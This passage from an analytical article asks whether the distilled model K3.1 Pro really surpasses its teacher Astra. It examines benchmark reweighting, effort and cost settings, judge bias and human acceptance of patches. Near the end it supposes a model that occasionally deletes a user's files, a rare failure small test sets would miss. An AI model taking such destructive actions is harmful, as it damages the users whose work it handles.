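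K3.1 Pro went from 2 points ahead of Astra to 11 behind, a fall of 13 points. If this came only from the 0.2 increase in the share of private tests, its margins on public and private tests would have to differ by 13/0.2 = 65 points. The student would have had to lead Astra by about 28 points on public tests and trail it by about 37 on private ones. Nothing in the published results is that extreme, so the new tests themselves must account for much of the fall.

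The table gives four of the nine tests in version 5. The scores come from IT之家 and the weights from Artificial Analysis.

| Test | Weight | Questions | K3.1 Pro | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Public | 67% | Highest of all models |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Public | 34% | Astra 63% |
| HLE-Diamond (hard academic questions) | 10% | Public | 37% | Claude Opus 5.5 68% |
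| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Private | 25.5% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 28% |

Two of K3.1 Pro's worst results are on public tests. Terminal-Bench-Science accounts for about 4.4 of the 11 points by which K3.1 Pro trails Astra (15% of 29). Version 5 also dropped GDPval-AA, a test of office work on which K3.1 Pro had come third, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and Meta's Muse Wonder Full.

Harder questions also widen the gap between models' scores. CritPt, a set of 70 physics problems, is now scored on only 40, after Artificial Analysis removed 30 that seven leading models had solved in every attempt. Suppose two models both solve those 30, and one solves 30 of the remaining 40 while the other solves 20. They score 86% and 71% on the full set but 75% and 50% on the remaining 40, so the gap grows from about 14 points to 25 although neither model has changed.

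On version 5, K3.1 Pro lost nine points, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58 and Astra gained four. The student's strengths were evidently narrower than its earlier score suggested. Either overfitting to familiar tests or legitimate training focused on terminal and office work could explain this. New tests limit how much overfitting can raise a score, even when they are public, because a model can't have trained on questions that weren't yet published. But they can't show which explanation is right. In either case, the broader comparison does not support the claim that K3.1 Pro has overtaken Astra in general.

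The gap also varies by subject. In early November, the two models tied at 58 in strategy and operations on Artificial Analysis's indexes for professional fields. Astra led by two points in medicine, four in finance, seven in both law and economics, and 12 in engineering.

### The same tools and the same computing

Most current models have adjustable effort settings. On the older index, Astra scored 46 at its lowest setting and 53 at its highest, and K3 scored 30 and 44. Claude Opus 5.5 gains 23 points on version 5 between its lowest and highest settings, while its cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. A developer that ran its own model at full effort and the teacher at a middle setting could report a lead of several points even if the two models were equally capable.

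A fair comparison therefore fixes the software around the model, the number of steps and the effort. It can compare the two models at their best or at equal spending. On the older index, K3.1 Pro scored 55 at about $1.98 per task, while Astra scored 53 at $3.26, 52 at $2.31 and 51 at $1.73. At equal spending, the student's lead would have been three or four points, compared with two at full effort. Prices are a rough guide to computing, since they include each company's profit margin. A student can be better value than its teacher without being more capable, so the claim should specify which is meant.

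### Whether people accept the work

The maintainers in METR's study would have merged only about 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests, so a student that leads on tests may not lead under human review. FrontierCode 2.0 is meant to measure what maintainers want. Artificial Analysis grades the work with tests and a written rubric, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as the judge. The maintainers helped build the tasks but don't read the answers, although IT之家 describes them as scoring the work themselves.

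A judge from the same model family as the teacher may favor the student's answers. In Petrov and colleagues' olympiad experiment, an OpenAI model was too generous to solutions by other OpenAI models, and a student trained on Astra's output may have picked up the same style. To reduce this kind of bias, Artificial Analysis draws the judges for its private test of office work from a panel of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

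The Information reported in July that K3 had topped an Arena coding leaderboard, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Arena ranks models by users' votes, which are closer to human acceptance. But voters can reward style, as crowd workers did when they rated models that imitated ChatGPT. The result is also for K3, so it isn't evidence about K3.1 Pro and Astra.

To settle whether a student has overtaken its teacher, reviewers would have to judge both models' work without knowing which model wrote it, with some human work mixed in, as METR did. If reviewers accept 30% of the teacher's patches and 40% of the student's, a study needs about 350 patches from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. METR's study averaged about 60 per model.

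### Looking again after some months

Within hours of K3's release, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably the model worked in practice. Waiting helps because testers write new questions after the student's training has ended, users run into faults, and outsiders can examine the weights. Artificial Analysis has also introduced a Progress Index that places models released since November 2022 on a single scale, so later readers will not have to compare a 55 from one version with a 46 from another.

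Several estimates suggest that followers generally trail leaders by months. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* matched each leading open model to the first closed model with the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had shrunk to between 2.2 and 3.4 months by mid-2026. The Economist cites researchers who put Chinese AI about three to six months behind the best American models. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation.

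These lags depend on the index used to calculate them. The best open model (counting K3.1 Pro, whose weights had not yet been released) trailed the leader by 3 points on version 4.3 of the index and by 12 on version 5, so a lag calculated from version 5 would probably be longer. Khan's figure estimates how the same Chinese companies would do without access to American output, which nobody has observed. An average lag behind the frontier also doesn't show whether a particular student has passed its teacher, because a model three months behind the best may already be ahead of the older model that taught it.

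We may soon be able to test Khan's estimate. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data harvested from its models by 90–99%, though it warns that the effect may not last. The gap should widen over the next few releases if followers depend heavily on that data, and hold steady if their own engineering matters more. The result will be hard to interpret, because Washington said in November that it would also tighten its chip restrictions, which would slow the same companies.

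Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese technology blog LatePost, he said distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to truly surpass the leaders. The Economist compares China to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

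The comparison suits a student that only copies its teacher, but Moonshot also uses reinforcement learning. Such training would be expected to produce leads like K3.1 Pro's first place on Terminal-Bench, where tests decide the score.

### Qualities that nobody has scored

Comparisons of a student with its teacher cover only what someone has found a way to score. The Intelligence Index mainly tests English text, and Artificial Analysis measures other languages separately. A student from a Chinese company could be better than its teacher at helping Chinese customers, and its index score would not reflect that.

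Small test sets also miss rare failures. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, which Artificial Analysis runs three times each. A model that deletes a user's files once in every 1,000 tasks has only about an 18% chance of doing so in those 198 attempts, and even then the failure would lower its score by half a point. So a student and teacher with equal scores could differ tenfold in how often they do serious damage.

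Other qualities have no agreed score. A good assistant points out problems the user did not ask about, admits when it is unsure, and leaves work that a colleague can take over. If a student lost these habits in training, the loss would not show up in its test scores, even if the tests included more private questions of the same kind. To find it, people would need to use both models for their own work over a long period, and they may disagree about which is better.
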